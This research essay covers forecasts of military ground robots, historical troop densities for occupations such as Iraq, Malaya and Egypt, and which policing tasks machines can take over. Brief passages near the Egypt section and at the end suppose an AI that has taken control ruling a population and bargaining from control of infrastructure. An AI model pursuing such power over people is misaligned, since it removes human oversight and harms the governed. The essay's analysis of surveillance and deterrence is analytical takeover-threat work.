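Heidi Shyu, then the US Army's acquisition chief, admitted that the Army would fall well short of the 2015 goal. She called it "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. Congress had provided little money at the start. The act set aside $100 million to demonstrate uncrewed combat aircraft and ground vehicles, while the Navy aimed to pay $750 million for a single planned destroyer.

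The same act set a goal for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed by 2010. The Pentagon missed that goal too, so the difficulty of driving over rough ground can't fully explain why it missed the one for ground vehicles. Congress set both goals before anyone had built a suitable machine, and the ground goal depended on a programme that was later cancelled.

Russia's army received only several hundred ground robots in 2024, according to Defence Minister Andrei Belousov in TASS's *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army* (2025). Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet* cites an April 2026 estimate by StateWatch, a think tank in Kyiv, that ground robots handled about 0.2% of Russian military logistics. StateWatch also put production at hundreds of robots a year, which looks too low for 2026 as a whole, since Vivdych reports a Ukrainian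 count of more than 4,000 hits on Russian ground robots. Even several thousand robots would be far from 30% of an army's equipment.

The "combat power" version of the forecast can't be scored, because nobody seems to have defined a unit of combat power. If aerial drones count, Russia may well have passed 30%, because drones now do so much of the fighting.

Carleton-Smith's aim was less precise. The Defense Post's *Quarter of British Soldiers Could Be Robots By 2030s, Top General Says* reports that he imagined armoured vehicles acting as "motherships" for teams of robots. In October 2023, Hinton could not point to any army that had integrated ground robots at scale, except for bomb disposal. The British Army then had about two years left to make these robot teams commonplace.

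More modest forecasts have been more accurate. In January 2014, US Army Colonel Chris Cross said scientists at a seminar found it "hard to conceive" of fighting in 2035 without some type of uncrewed combat platform (Vergun, 2014, *Smarter robots likely in Army's future, planners say*). About ten years later, Ukraine was using armed ground robots. Cross himself predicted that robots could join supply convoys "fairly quickly", but in 2026 the US Army was still choosing companies to build supply robots for its infantry, after cancelling its Robotic Combat Vehicle.

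Officials have also been too pessimistic, as Anisimov was after the Uran-9's trial in Syria, so there is little reason to assume that every forecast about ground robots is too high. The forecasts that failed worst were about robots' share of the whole force. Reaching such a share requires robots to work in many roles at once. It also requires an army to replace equipment it already owns, and armies keep tanks for decades.

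### Reasons to overstate

Most of the speakers made their forecasts while trying to solve a problem with money or recruits. In 2014, the US Army expected to shrink from 540,000 people to 420,000 by 2019, according to IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Army Considers Replacing Thousands of Soldiers With Robots*. That 22% cut is close to the quarter of a brigade that Cone hoped robots could replace. He was looking for ways to keep the Army's capability with fewer soldiers, so his figure probably reflects the budget more than what robots could do.

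When Carter spoke, the government was postponing a five-year defence review in which the military hoped to get more money for robotic warfare, and a large, memorable number helped the case for funding.

Russia's motive was partly fear of falling behind. Allik, Fahey and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots*, quote a Russian author who wrote in 2016 that the US armed forces expected robots to make up 30% of their combat vehicles by 2030. The closest American target in the table is the one Congress set for 2015, which the Army had already missed, so Russian planners may have been trying to match a number that the United States could not reach either. Marcinek and Han (2023), in *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, note that some Russian strategists advised against matching rivals' capabilities at all. Bendett (2021), in Breaking Defense's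 *Inside Russia's Robot Army*, pointed out that Russia faced the same technical hurdles as the United States.

Ukraine needs robots because it is short of infantry, a shortage that The Insider blames on failed mobilisation policies and widespread desertion. Ambitious targets can reassure soldiers and their families and give manufacturers a reason to expand. Fedorov announced the plan for 25,000 UGVs after meeting manufacturers, and the ministry was already signing contracts for 2027. 24 Канал reports that the 3rd Army Corps' own brigades are below full strength, so some of the posts that robots "replace" may already have been empty.

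Fedorov's ministry also stood to benefit from good news about combat. According to The Insider, he said in December 2025 that a robot had ambushed a Russian armoured vehicle, disabled it and killed several soldiers. Euromaidan Press' *Some Ukrainian bomber drones aren’t carrying bombs anymore* describes what appears to be the same encounter, but reports that it happened by accident during a night trial and that the vehicle escaped. The vehicle may have broken down later, but a planned ambush and a chance meeting are quite different evidence of what the robot can do.

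A forecaster with a motive to exaggerate can still be right. Milley had retired by 2024 and no longer had a budget to defend, but he still guessed between a quarter and a third.

### Whether Ukraine's results justify more trust

Ukraine's results are a good reason to trust forecasts about supply. The ministry reached about 88% of its purchase target roughly on time, far better than the American or Russian record. Monthly supply and evacuation missions more than quadrupled between January and October (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). In November, a battalion commander estimated that ground robots handled about 80% of the 3rd Army Corps' front-line logistics (EconoTimes, 2026, *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*).

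That estimate comes from one officer and covers a whole corps, which is among the army's heaviest users of robots. The last fifth is probably the hardest to automate, since it would include runs in bad weather and to places where robots get stuck. Fedorov's 100% is easier to reach if "robotic systems" include the heavy aerial drones that already carry part of the load.

The results are much weaker evidence about replacing infantry, because most robots do other work. One Ukrainian officer told The Insider that 47% of ground robot missions were logistics and evacuation and about 25% were engineering, which leaves 28% for combat and special tasks. Farr (2026), in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second*, puts logistics and evacuation at about 95% of tasks in the units that use robots most.

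The Lowy Institute concludes that robots are not replacing infantry, and the failed assault by 28 robots that Axe described fits that view. Fedorov's newest goal also suggests he is not satisfied with the results so far. In September, he gave Ukraine a year to take a Russian position without infantry, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). Zelensky had already announced such a capture in April, and in July a Ukrainian brigade landed armed robots from uncrewed boats on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, so Fedorov presumably has something larger or more lasting in mind.

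Carter's 30,000 robots look affordable at Ukrainian prices. A Ukrainian supply robot costs $23,000, so 30,000 would cost $690 million. Ukraine contracted over 22,000 in about half a year. But Carter's robots might not replace 30,000 soldiers. If each robot needed three soldiers, they would occupy all 90,000 people in his army.

The 3rd Army Corps' deadline falls at the end of this month. A fair test would compare the number of infantry on the same stretch of front before and after, and include the people who now run the robots in the second count. Even then, the cause of any reduction would be hard to identify. Aerial drones, mines and artillery already let a few soldiers hold long stretches of the front that Livingstone described, so the corps could have 30% fewer infantry there even if ground robots had replaced none of them.

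## How many people it takes to occupy a territory

The work of an occupation grows with the number of inhabitants. In parts of Ukraine, a dozen fighters hold several kilometres of front, but they could not also govern a city behind it. Military planners therefore measure occupation forces by troop density, the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. The best-known rule of thumb is about 20 per 1,000.

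For the village of a thousand people, that means 20 soldiers and police. If half of them do support work (an invented share) and the rest work eight-hour shifts, about three are on the street at any time.

### Where the figure of 20 came from

The rule goes back to *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* by the RAND analyst Quinlivan (1995), which compared the numbers of soldiers and police that governments had used to keep order in past operations. Quinlivan argued that the number of guerrillas matters much less than the number of inhabitants, because the main job is to protect the inhabitants and cut guerrillas off from their support, which takes guards wherever people live. He quoted Richard Clutterbuck, who wrote about the British campaign in Malaya and called the usual ratios of soldiers to guerrillas "a dangerous illusion".

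The table applies the densities from some of Quinlivan's cases to Iraq, which had about 25 million people in 2003, and to a world of 8 billion.

| Operation | Soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants | Same density in Iraq | Same density worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | 55,000 | 18 million |
| India's campaign in Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 | 143,000 | 46 million |
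| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 165,000 | 53 million |
| Britain in Malaya, 1952, and in Northern Ireland | 20 | 500,000 | 160 million |

Twenty was the top of this range. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and noted that the forces had not always succeeded, but later writers treated the figure as a requirement. According to *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (Woodford, 2016), the US Army's counterinsurgency manual adopted it in 2006. The 2009 manual for all the services left it out, and by 2014 neither manual gave any benchmark. The foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density*, an army history of seven operations, says the figure rests on questionable assumptions.

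Forces of the same density had very different results in two of Quinlivan's cases. The US Constabulary, a police-style force, had one member for every 450 Germans, and Quinlivan judged it entirely adequate for keeping public order and controlling the black market. The United Nations had the same density in Cambodia in the early 1990s, with about 20,000 soldiers and police for 9.1 million people, but it had no presence of its own outside the large towns and no plausible way to coerce the armed factions or protect civilians from them.

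Germany's army had surrendered, whereas Cambodia's factions still had their weapons. The Constabulary also took over from a much larger force. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Formula for Iraq* says the US deployment in West Germany peaked at 1.6 million. So a small force may be enough to police a country only after a larger force has defeated it.

### Iraq in 2003

In February 2003, General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told the Senate that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand troops. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld replied that it was not logical for an occupation to need as many troops as the war itself (Edelstein 2004, *Occupational Hazards*). But the occupation had to deal with Iraq's 25 million inhabitants, far more people than the army it had fought in the war.

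At 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants, Iraq needed 500,000. According to The Wilson Quarterly, James Dobbins of RAND scaled the density of NATO's force in Kosovo up to Iraq's population and got a similar figure, 526,000.

The United States had 150,000 troops in Iraq when Baghdad fell, according to Downsizing Government's *Rightsizing U.S. Ground Forces*. By August there were about 140,000 American troops and 21,000 from other countries, according to a passage from Todd Purdum's history of the war reposted on the website 911plus. Together, that was 6.4 troops per 1,000 inhabitants, about a third of the ratio required by the rule.

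Keeping 500,000 soldiers in Iraq for years would have required a far larger army, because soldiers go home between tours. If tours last six months and a third of the army is deployed at any time, each soldier has a year between tours. Quinlivan thought a year was too short for units to retrain properly for their other missions. Even that schedule would have required 1.5 million soldiers, about three times the US Army's active strength in 2003.

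### The whole world

Occupying the whole world at the same density would take 160 million soldiers and police, several times as many as serve in all the world's armed forces. Even at the Constabulary's density, it would take 18 million.

These totals are mainly a reason not to imagine a world conqueror with a conventional army. The figure of 160 million assumes that every country is as hard to control as Malaya was during an insurgency, and that no country already has people keeping order. But every country has police. The United States had about 2.3 sworn officers per 1,000 people when Quinlivan wrote. At that ratio, the world would have about 18 million police officers today, as many as the Constabulary's density requires. A conqueror whom those officers obeyed could start with a force of that size without recruiting anyone.

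### Does a higher density bring success?

The best statistical support for a high troop density comes from a study for the Pentagon, *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010). It examined 41 campaigns against insurgents since the Second World War and estimated that a government has a 50% chance of success with 16 troops per 1,000 inhabitants and a 75% chance with 40.

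They used a standard statistical method, logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to successes and failures. Their two published points imply a chance of success of roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−(D − 16)/22)),

where D is the troop density. At D = 20, this gives about 55%, so even an army that followed the rule would fail almost half the time. The curve also implies a 33% chance of success with no troops at all, so it is a poor guide to very small forces.

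Kneece and colleagues got this result partly because they counted only the inhabitants of the areas where fighting took place, and partly because they counted a campaign as a success if the government avoided military defeat. A war that dragged on without a winner therefore counted as a success, though an occupier that wanted taxes and working factories probably wouldn't consider it one.

Their counts also conflict. They report four losses among the 25 campaigns with more than 20 troops per 1,000. Elsewhere they report that four of the eight campaigns between 20 and 40 failed, as did three of the 18 at 40 or more, for a total of seven. On either count, governments with more than 20 troops per 1,000 did better than those with fewer, which lost most of their campaigns.

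Jeffrey Friedman's 2011 study found a much weaker effect. According to Woodford, Friedman started with a list of 173 insurgencies since the First World War and added his own data on troop numbers, area and population. He found no support for a threshold at 20. Neither the total number of troops nor the number per unit of area had a statistical relationship with the outcome. Higher density within the area of fighting did help, but increasing it from 5 to 80 per 1,000 raised the probability of success by less than 15%. On the curve above, the same increase raises the probability from 38% to 95%.

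Friedman's larger sample is a reason to give his result more weight, but no study has settled the question. Woodford describes three analyses that used the same US Army database and reached very different conclusions. One dropped troop density because it had no significant relationship with success. Another put the minimum at 2.8 per 1,000, rising with the level of violence. The third, by Kneece and colleagues, changed how some of the outcomes were scored.

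Armies also tend to send more troops to wars that are going badly, which makes large forces look less effective than they are. None of these studies could assign troops at random, so Friedman's small effect does not prove that an occupier could safely send 5 soldiers per 1,000 instead of 80.

The number of troops needed seems to depend heavily on how popular the insurgents are. The Dupuy Institute, a research group, studied 109 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations and compared the number of government troops with the number of insurgents. Woodford reports that governments facing a broadly popular insurgency lost every time they had five or fewer troops per insurgent, and won three-quarters of the time with ten or more. When the insurgency had only a limited political basis, the ratio made little difference as long as it favoured the government.

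### Governing through local people

Most of the soldiers and police in an occupied country can be locals. Quinlivan's figure for Malaya includes about 40,000 regular soldiers, 29,800 police and 41,300 special constables, for 5.5 million inhabitants. The police and constables were mostly local recruits. The regular soldiers, some of them Malay, amounted to only about 7 per 1,000 inhabitants. Britain could also call on a Home Guard of 210,000, though not all of them were armed or active at any one time.

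If N is the number of inhabitants, d the troop density and s the share of the force recruited locally, the number of outsiders needed is

N × (d/1,000) × (1 − s).

In Malaya, locals made up about 64% of the force. With the same share in Iraq, a force of 500,000 would have needed about 180,000 foreigners, not many more than the 161,000 who were there in August 2003. By this measure, the coalition mainly lacked 320,000 Iraqi soldiers and police who would work with it, and it had disbanded the Iraqi army that May. Kneece and colleagues found that the force in Iraq later reached 20 per 1,000 residents, at the peak of the American surge, but only if Iraqi forces are counted.

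Local recruits also know things that foreigners do not. A village policeman speaks the language and can tell who is a stranger. In a dissertation on insurgencies between 1945 and 2006, Peić argues that governments arm civilian self-defence units because the units are cheap and supply local intelligence. They also show other villagers that some of their neighbours have taken the government's side. In the village, one such neighbour might find the two secret collaborators faster than 20 foreign soldiers could.

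Britain's long occupation of Egypt shows that an occupier can hold a territory with few of its own troops. Britain sent about 30,000 troops in 1882 and later kept fewer than 10,000 there, according to Edelstein. Egypt had about 10 million people by 1900, so that was at most 1 British soldier per 1,000 people. Egyptians filled the government posts, under rulers whom Britain watched closely. Britain tightened its control when the more nationalist Abbas II took the throne in 1892.

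The United States relied on Japanese officials after 1945, partly because few Americans knew the language or how the country worked. It kept the emperor and most of the bureaucracy, though it barred about 200,000 people from public office. Japan had more than 70 million people, so the initial force of 450,000 amounted to only about 6 troops per 1,000 residents.

Britain in India and Germany in occupied Denmark both relied on local people to govern. Most of the soldiers, police and clerks who served the British in India were Indians. Denmark's own government stayed in office for more than three years after the German invasion of April 1940, and its officials and police went on working. Those officials already knew who owed taxes in each town, so Germany did not have to find out.

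An occupier that depends on local officials is vulnerable if they stop cooperating. After a wave of strikes and sabotage, Denmark's government stopped cooperating in August 1943, and Germany declared martial law. A foreign garrison therefore has to be large enough to deal with at least some refusals and to make officials believe that refusing would be dangerous.

### Why some populations cooperate

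Edelstein studied 24 completed or long-running occupations since 1815 and judged seven successes, four mixed and 13 failures. He left out colonies and wartime conquests such as Germany's in France because those occupiers did not plan to leave. He argued that people put up with foreign soldiers when they need help rebuilding, fear the same outside enemy as the occupier, and believe the occupier will go home.

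| Condition | Successes | Mixed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People needed help | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| They partly needed it | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| They did not need it | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Shared outside threat | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Threat from groups inside the country | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| No such threat | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Credible promise to leave | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly credible promise | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| No credible promise | 0 | 2 | 10 |

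The link between outside threats and success looks very strong, but six of the seven successes began around the end of the Second World War. Those six also shared other circumstances, including a crushing defeat and the start of the Cold War, so 24 cases cannot show how much the threat itself contributed. Edelstein also notes that the three conditions are partly results of success. People are more likely to trust an occupier's promises if the occupation is going well.

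Troop numbers alone don't explain well why some occupations succeed and others fail. The Soviet Union had about 200,000 troops in eastern Austria after 1945, while the Western powers had between 20,000 and 100,000 in the rest of the country. Edelstein counts the Western occupation as a success and the Soviet one as a failure, because Austrians voted against communism and Austria did not become a Soviet ally. The Soviet troops did extract reparations, a task that depends less on consent. Edelstein also counts Vietnam's occupation of Cambodia as a failure, though Vietnam kept as many as 180,000 troops in a country of fewer than 10 million people.

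According to The Wilson Quarterly, Dobbins thinks success depends mainly on how much the occupiers invest, rather than on the occupied country's wealth, culture or ethnic make-up. Edelstein replies that this line of research leaves out why occupiers are willing to stay and why the inhabitants let them. The two views are compatible if a shared enemy made the United States willing to pay for a long occupation of Japan and the Japanese willing to accept it.

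Adding troops can also reduce cooperation. Edelstein later extended his study to 26 cases in a book. *Occupational Hazards*, the Cato Institute's page for an event about the book, says that success takes a massive, long-term commitment, but that a large occupation can provoke a nationalist reaction. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* found that armies fighting insurgents abroad needed a lower troop density when they sought the population's support than when they relied on coercion. That may be partly because armies turn to coercion where people already hate them.

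The number of soldiers an occupier needs depends heavily on how many inhabitants cooperate, and on whether they include the police and officials. But cooperation itself depends partly on the soldiers' presence. Kalyvas found that people in civil wars often cooperate with whoever has armed forces nearby, so withdrawing soldiers may also reduce cooperation.

Edelstein's standard for success also requires more than staying in power. He counts Britain's occupation of Egypt as a failure because it was costly, fed a nationalist movement, and lasted much longer than Britain had intended. The historian Niall Ferguson calls it a success because it protected Britain's access to the Suez Canal. Britain promised to leave nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907 but did not fully withdraw until 1954. A ruler who never intended to leave, whether a dictator or an AI, might consider 72 years of grudging obedience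 a success.

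## Which parts of policing and occupation machines can do

An occupier's soldiers and police watch people, identify suspects, deter trouble, check papers and vehicles, search houses, arrest and detain people, judge cases, and bargain with local leaders. A machine that took over any of these jobs could lower the troop density an occupier needs. In the 1920s, Britain used bombers to try to control Iraq with fewer troops.

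### Air control in Iraq

When a revolt broke out in Iraq in 1920, Britain had about 60,000 troops there, or roughly 20 for every 1,000 inhabitants, and needed 19 more battalions to win. The historian James Corum writes in *Air Control* that the campaign cost £40 million, that more than 2,200 soldiers on the British side were killed, missing or wounded, and that an estimated 8,450 rebels died. The Royal Air Force (RAF), a new service that the army and navy wanted to absorb, offered to keep order for much less money. It took command of the forces in Iraq on 1 October 1922, with eight squadrons of aircraft and four companies of armoured cars.

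Until then, Britain had usually punished a rebellious tribe by sending a column of soldiers to burn its villages and crops. Air control replaced the column with bombers. *British Air Power in Peripheral Conflict, 1919-1976* (Hoffman, 1989) describes the usual steps. A British political officer summoned a tribe accused of an offence, judged the case and set a fine. If the tribe stayed away or refused to pay, the RAF warned it and then made a small raid, concentrating on the chief's house. The raids continued until the tribe gave in. They were meant to make normal life impossible by wrecking houses, killing livestock and interrupting the harvest. Hoffman attributes the method's success partly to demands that the tribe could meet.

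Hoffman largely accepts the RAF's claim that it tried to avoid killing people, but Corum is more sceptical. Corum quotes draft notes in which the RAF boasted that four or five aircraft could kill or injure a third of a village's inhabitants within 45 minutes. He also found that crews on India's North-West Frontier often bombed without warning.

Sometimes the RAF only had to threaten force. At the start of the experiment, the Iraqi government summoned 42 sheikhs to a conference, and only one came. The RAF moved aircraft and armoured cars within sight of the most important tribes, then dropped leaflets explaining what would happen if the sheikhs stayed away. Within a day all 42 had agreed to a meeting, and the RAF had not dropped a bomb (Newton, *The RAF's Special Force Before the Special Duties Squadrons*). The story comes from the RAF's commander in Iraq, who had reason to present it favourably.

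Newton reports that the cost of the garrison eventually fell by almost 75%. Part of that saving came from shifting costs to India and Iraq. Corum notes that Indian army troops replaced British ones at India's expense, and that Iraqi taxes supported the local forces. Iraqi levies and police numbered about 15,000, or 5 for every 1,000 inhabitants, not counting the Indian troops and the RAF. So aircraft probably let Britain hold Iraq with far fewer soldiers than in 1920, but Britain still needed thousands.

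The ground forces had to deal with anyone who did not give in. The RAF bombed Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud's town for several months without noticeably weakening his supporters' morale. His men hid their camps and moved at night. Britain needed three years of combined air and ground operations to drive him into exile, and he came back in 1930.

The RAF also needed people on the ground to tell it whom to bomb. John Glubb, an army officer who worked for the RAF in Iraq, pointed out that a marching column soon learned who its enemies were, because friendly villages sent out delegations and hostile ones opened fire. A pilot saw only tents, flocks and houses. The RAF therefore posted intelligence officers, called Special Service Officers, to live among the tribes and learn Arabic.

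Glubb's account of an early mission shows what these officers added. The government sent him to tell a group of villages to pay their taxes or face bombing. He spent two days talking with the sheikhs and learned that farmers upstream had diverted the water, so the villages had no crops to sell. The sheikhs still refused to go to town and see the official in charge, so Glubb led a flight of aircraft that bombed their houses. The sheikhs then came in, and he helped them negotiate an agreement with the interior minister to regulate the water. The bombing brought them to the meeting, but it would not have produced any tax money without Glubb's discovery about the water.

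Air control worked worst in towns. During the Arab revolt in Palestine from 1936 to 1939, the local RAF commander, Arthur Harris, proposed dropping a large bomb on each village that "speaks out of turn". The army refused and restricted aircraft to tasks such as protecting convoys. Hoffman concludes that British air strikes were useless in conflicts in which towns played a prominent part.

### Surveillance and police in Xinjiang

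A modern occupier can see much more than a 1920s pilot could. China has built one of the world's most intensive surveillance systems in Xinjiang, a western region of about 24 million people, many of them Uyghurs. According to *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold, 2019), the build-up followed attacks by Uyghur militants and the government's declaration of a "war on terror" in 2014. The system includes a predictive policing platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones to flag people as suspicious. Officials then question or detain them.

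China hired many police at the same time. In 2017, the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, estimated that the region was setting up about 7,500 small street police stations, each with 6 to 30 staff. Job advertisements listed about 12 assistant police posts per station, which would make 90,000 assistants. That is nearly 4 per 1,000 inhabitants, not counting regular police or soldiers, compared with 2.2 per 1,000 inhabitants for the US Constabulary in occupied Germany.

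These recruits mostly did simple work. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State* describes assistant police as low-paid contract staff who in theory have no power to enforce the law and who work under a smaller number of trained officers. Detention also required staff. Zenz's *The Xinjiang Police Files* reports that leaked instructions for the region's re-education camps describe police units with assault weapons and show guards handcuffing detainees.

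Surveillance on this scale can create work, because somebody has to follow up each alert. Suppose, with invented figures, that software screens the village of a thousand people once a week. It always flags the two secret collaborators, but also 1% of everyone else, so each week it flags about 12 people, 10 of them innocent. If two officers spend half a day on each person, the village needs more than two full-time officers just to follow up alerts, which is about as many as the Constabulary had for all its work.

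Xinjiang is the best modern test of mass surveillance over a population that the state considers hostile, and the state still kept police on the street there. This does not prove that a surveillance state needs so many police. Labour was cheap, and Zenz and Leibold treat the hiring partly as a way to co-opt ethnic minorities, so China may have recruited more people than the work required. The software also predates today's AI models.

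### Remote guns in the West Bank

In 2022, Israel installed remote-controlled guns at two places in the occupied West Bank. A pair stood on a guard tower above the Al-Aroub refugee camp, according to the Associated Press report *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*. The other system overlooked a roadblock on Shuhada Street in Hebron, where protesters and soldiers had often clashed, according to *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, a Haaretz report reposted by AURDIP.

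Israel's remote-controlled guns in the West Bank fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. A soldier in a protected position picks the target, and software tracks it and allows for wind and distance. The Israeli army called the system a trial and said it did not include live ammunition, according to VICE's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank*.

Residents of Al-Aroub told the Associated Press that the guns fired without warning and repeatedly drenched the camp in gas. A shopkeeper said his family had learned not to open the door or window. The guns could therefore keep people indoors, which may be all that a curfew requires. But a student described almost nightly clashes in which soldiers stormed the camp while the guns fired, so the army still needed soldiers to operate inside the camp. The guns also may not have reduced the number of soldiers on duty, since their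 operators sat in the same tower.

### Drones over Kherson

Russia has used armed drones against civilians on a far larger scale in southern Ukraine. Russian units on the occupied left bank of the Dnipro River fly short-range drones over Ukrainian-governed towns on the right bank. In May 2025, UN investigators concluded that the attacks on Kherson city and 16 other localities were crimes against humanity (UN Geneva, 2025). By October, they had documented the same pattern along more than 300 km of the river. The attacks have killed over 200 civilians and injured over 2,000 since July 2024, according to local authorities cited in the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025).

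The drones carry live cameras, and their pilots have chased people on foot and in cars. They have also attacked ambulances, fire engines and repair crews. One woman told the investigators that she could not hang her laundry outside because it would show that somebody lived there. According to *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine's Kherson Oblast* (Mukhina, 2026), the region's governor has since said that drones strike up to 6,500 times a week, which is about one strike every 90 seconds.

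This is nearly pure denial. In November 2026, Ukrainian forces used a local ceasefire to move 167 trapped residents, 22 of them children, to safer places (Hyatt, 2026, *Ukrainian forces evacuate civilians around Kherson Oblast during Oleshky ceasefire*). Ukraine said Russian attacks resumed when the truce ended (Euronews, 2026, *Russia resumes attacks on Ukraine's Kherson region after truce ends, Kyiv says*).

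Yet the drones have not given Russia authority over the people of Kherson. Mukhina reports that 140,000 residents remain in the city, where Ukrainian officials still run the hospitals and repair the power lines. UN investigators concluded that Russia was trying to drive civilians out, and thousands have left. Kherson shows that a force with no soldiers on the ground can make a city nearly unlivable for more than two years without governing it. It doesn't show whether Russia could have ruled the right bank with drones, because Russia wasn't trying to.

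### Police robots in 2025 and 2026

Police robots do much gentler work. In June 2025, the Chinese city of Chengdu sent four-legged, wheeled and humanoid robots on patrol alongside officers, according to Newsgd, a Chinese news site. Hangzhou put 15 traffic robots on its streets for a public holiday on 1 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's robot police patrol cities during Labor Day holiday* (2026). By July, two humanoids were directing traffic at a crossroads in Shanghai and answering visitors' questions in English and Chinese, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots direct traffic in Shanghai* (2026).

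One traffic robot in Hangzhou is 1.88 m tall, weighs 98 kg and moves on wheels. It can spot an e-bike rider without a helmet and issue a polite warning, but it has no gun and no power to arrest, according to The Citizen's *China deploys robots to help police control traffic*. If the rider ignores the warning, a human officer has to act. The Next Web's *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* reports that this limit is deliberate. The robots also caused some disorder, because crowds blocked crossings to film them, according to The Independent's *China deploys country's first robot police squad* (2026).

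Robots for rougher police work are still mostly being planned or exhibited. Shenzhen intends to use robots to help with drunk-driving checks and to collect evidence of traffic offences, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Chinese companies showed humanoids meant for riot control at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, according to the OECD's AI-written summary *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026), but exhibiting them doesn't show that police can use them against a crowd that fights back.

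Police drones are more established. Many American police departments send them to emergency calls ahead of officers. The drones let officers see the scene sooner, but officers still have to go there to deal with it.

The table rates each task by the most advanced use in these cases and in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

| Task | Most advanced use so far | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Drones hover over Kherson, and cameras cover streets in Xinjiang | Mostly machines |
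| Identifying | Software flags suspects in Xinjiang, and officials follow up | Both |
| Deterring | Remote guns and armed drones, with a person choosing targets | Both |
| Checking | Chinese robots spot traffic offences but cannot stop anyone | Both |
| Searching | Small robots look inside before Israeli soldiers enter | Mostly people |
| Arresting | A drone led two surrendering Russians to Ukrainian soldiers | Mostly people |
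| Detaining | Cameras and electronic locks help guards | Mostly people |
| Judging | Software suggests whom to investigate | Mostly people |
| Bargaining | No clear case | People |

### The case for replacing patrols

Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF in the 1920s, thought the absence of soldiers was an advantage. According to a passage on the Global Policy Forum website, he argued that people would give in sooner if they had nobody to fight on the ground and no rifles to capture. Rebels could ambush small patrols but could not reach aircraft.

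The argument is stronger today because a drone can stay overhead and follow one person, whereas the RAF could only punish a whole village. Suppose a villager gains b from breaking a curfew, and any punishment would cost him L. Let p be the chance that the occupier punishes him if he breaks the curfew, and q the chance that it punishes him even if he obeys. Obeying is the better choice when

(p − q) × L > b.

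A foot patrol might catch one offender in 20, while cameras and drones might catch 18 in 20 (both figures are invented). If the occupier never punishes the wrong person with either method, cameras and drones let it get the same deterrence from a penalty one-eighteenth as severe.

The penalty may not require anyone to visit the villager. A government that controls banks, phones and electricity can remotely freeze his account or cut off his phone or power, which would blockade one household instead of a tribe. It could also replace many arrests with a summons, as the British did in Iraq, since a man with no money and no phone has a strong reason to report to the police station himself.

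Kalyvas's point about constant armed presence partly supports this case, because a drone that returns every hour may come close to being constantly present. If most people obey, a small police force might be enough to deal with the few who don't.

### Where surveillance and threats fail

Mistakes weaken the threat because they raise q. In Kherson, a resident may be attacked while gardening or parking her car, so obeying offers little protection, and moving away is the surest way to reduce the risk. An RAF flight commander on the North-West Frontier in the 1930s recalled another kind of mistake. After a warning, his orders allowed him to bomb any assembly of people, which normally meant ten. He once found nine, decided that was close enough and bombed them.

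Even rare errors add up. If software wrongly flags 1% of innocent villagers each week and its errors are random, it will flag 41% of them at least once in a year. Real errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those who work at night or visit relatives across the front line. These people would have the least reason to obey, and their relatives would notice the mistakes.

Better cameras can't identify someone who secretly helps the resistance but otherwise behaves like everyone else. He may pass on what he knows in a conversation at the well, with no phone nearby, so the occupier still needs informants. It could recruit and pay them by phone, perhaps without an officer like Glubb in every district. But informants also need protection, and drones are much better suited to retaliating after an informant is killed than to stopping a man with a knife from reaching her at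 night.

Walls are a more basic problem. Machines can attack people indoors. The UN investigators describe a drone that flew through a window and dropped a device that burned the house. In 2016, police in Dallas ended a standoff with a gunman in a college building by sending in a bomb disposal robot with an explosive charge, which killed him. Finding out who is inside and getting them out alive is harder. An occupier that used explosives on every family who refused to open the door would destroy homes and probably make many more enemies.

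An occupier could instead cut off the building's food and water, which doesn't require hands. But that takes days, punishes everyone inside, and may draw a crowd. It would also be a poor way to find a rifle that could be hidden in any of 200 houses.

### What better AI alone would change

Better AI would help most with watching and identifying people. If the village's weekly false alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, the software would flag about three people instead of 12, and following up would take roughly a quarter as much work. AI could also question those people by phone, so officers would visit only the ones whose answers did not make sense.

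Judging cases also doesn't require a body. The political officers in Iraq heard a case, decided it and set a fine, and current AI models could do a version of that in the tribe's own language. The main obstacle is that governments have kept these decisions in human hands. A dictator who cared little about wrongful punishment could change that quickly, and so could an AI that had already taken control.

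It is harder to predict whether machines could do the bargaining. An AI could talk to every sheikh at once and remember every quarrel over water, which no British officer could. It might have found the reason for the unpaid taxes without spending two days as a guest. But the sheikhs may have told Glubb about the water because he had come alone and eaten with them. The minister's presence also mattered, because the sheikhs wanted a promise from somebody who could keep it. An AI could make a credible promise if it controlled the canal gates, but not if it merely spoke for a distant government.

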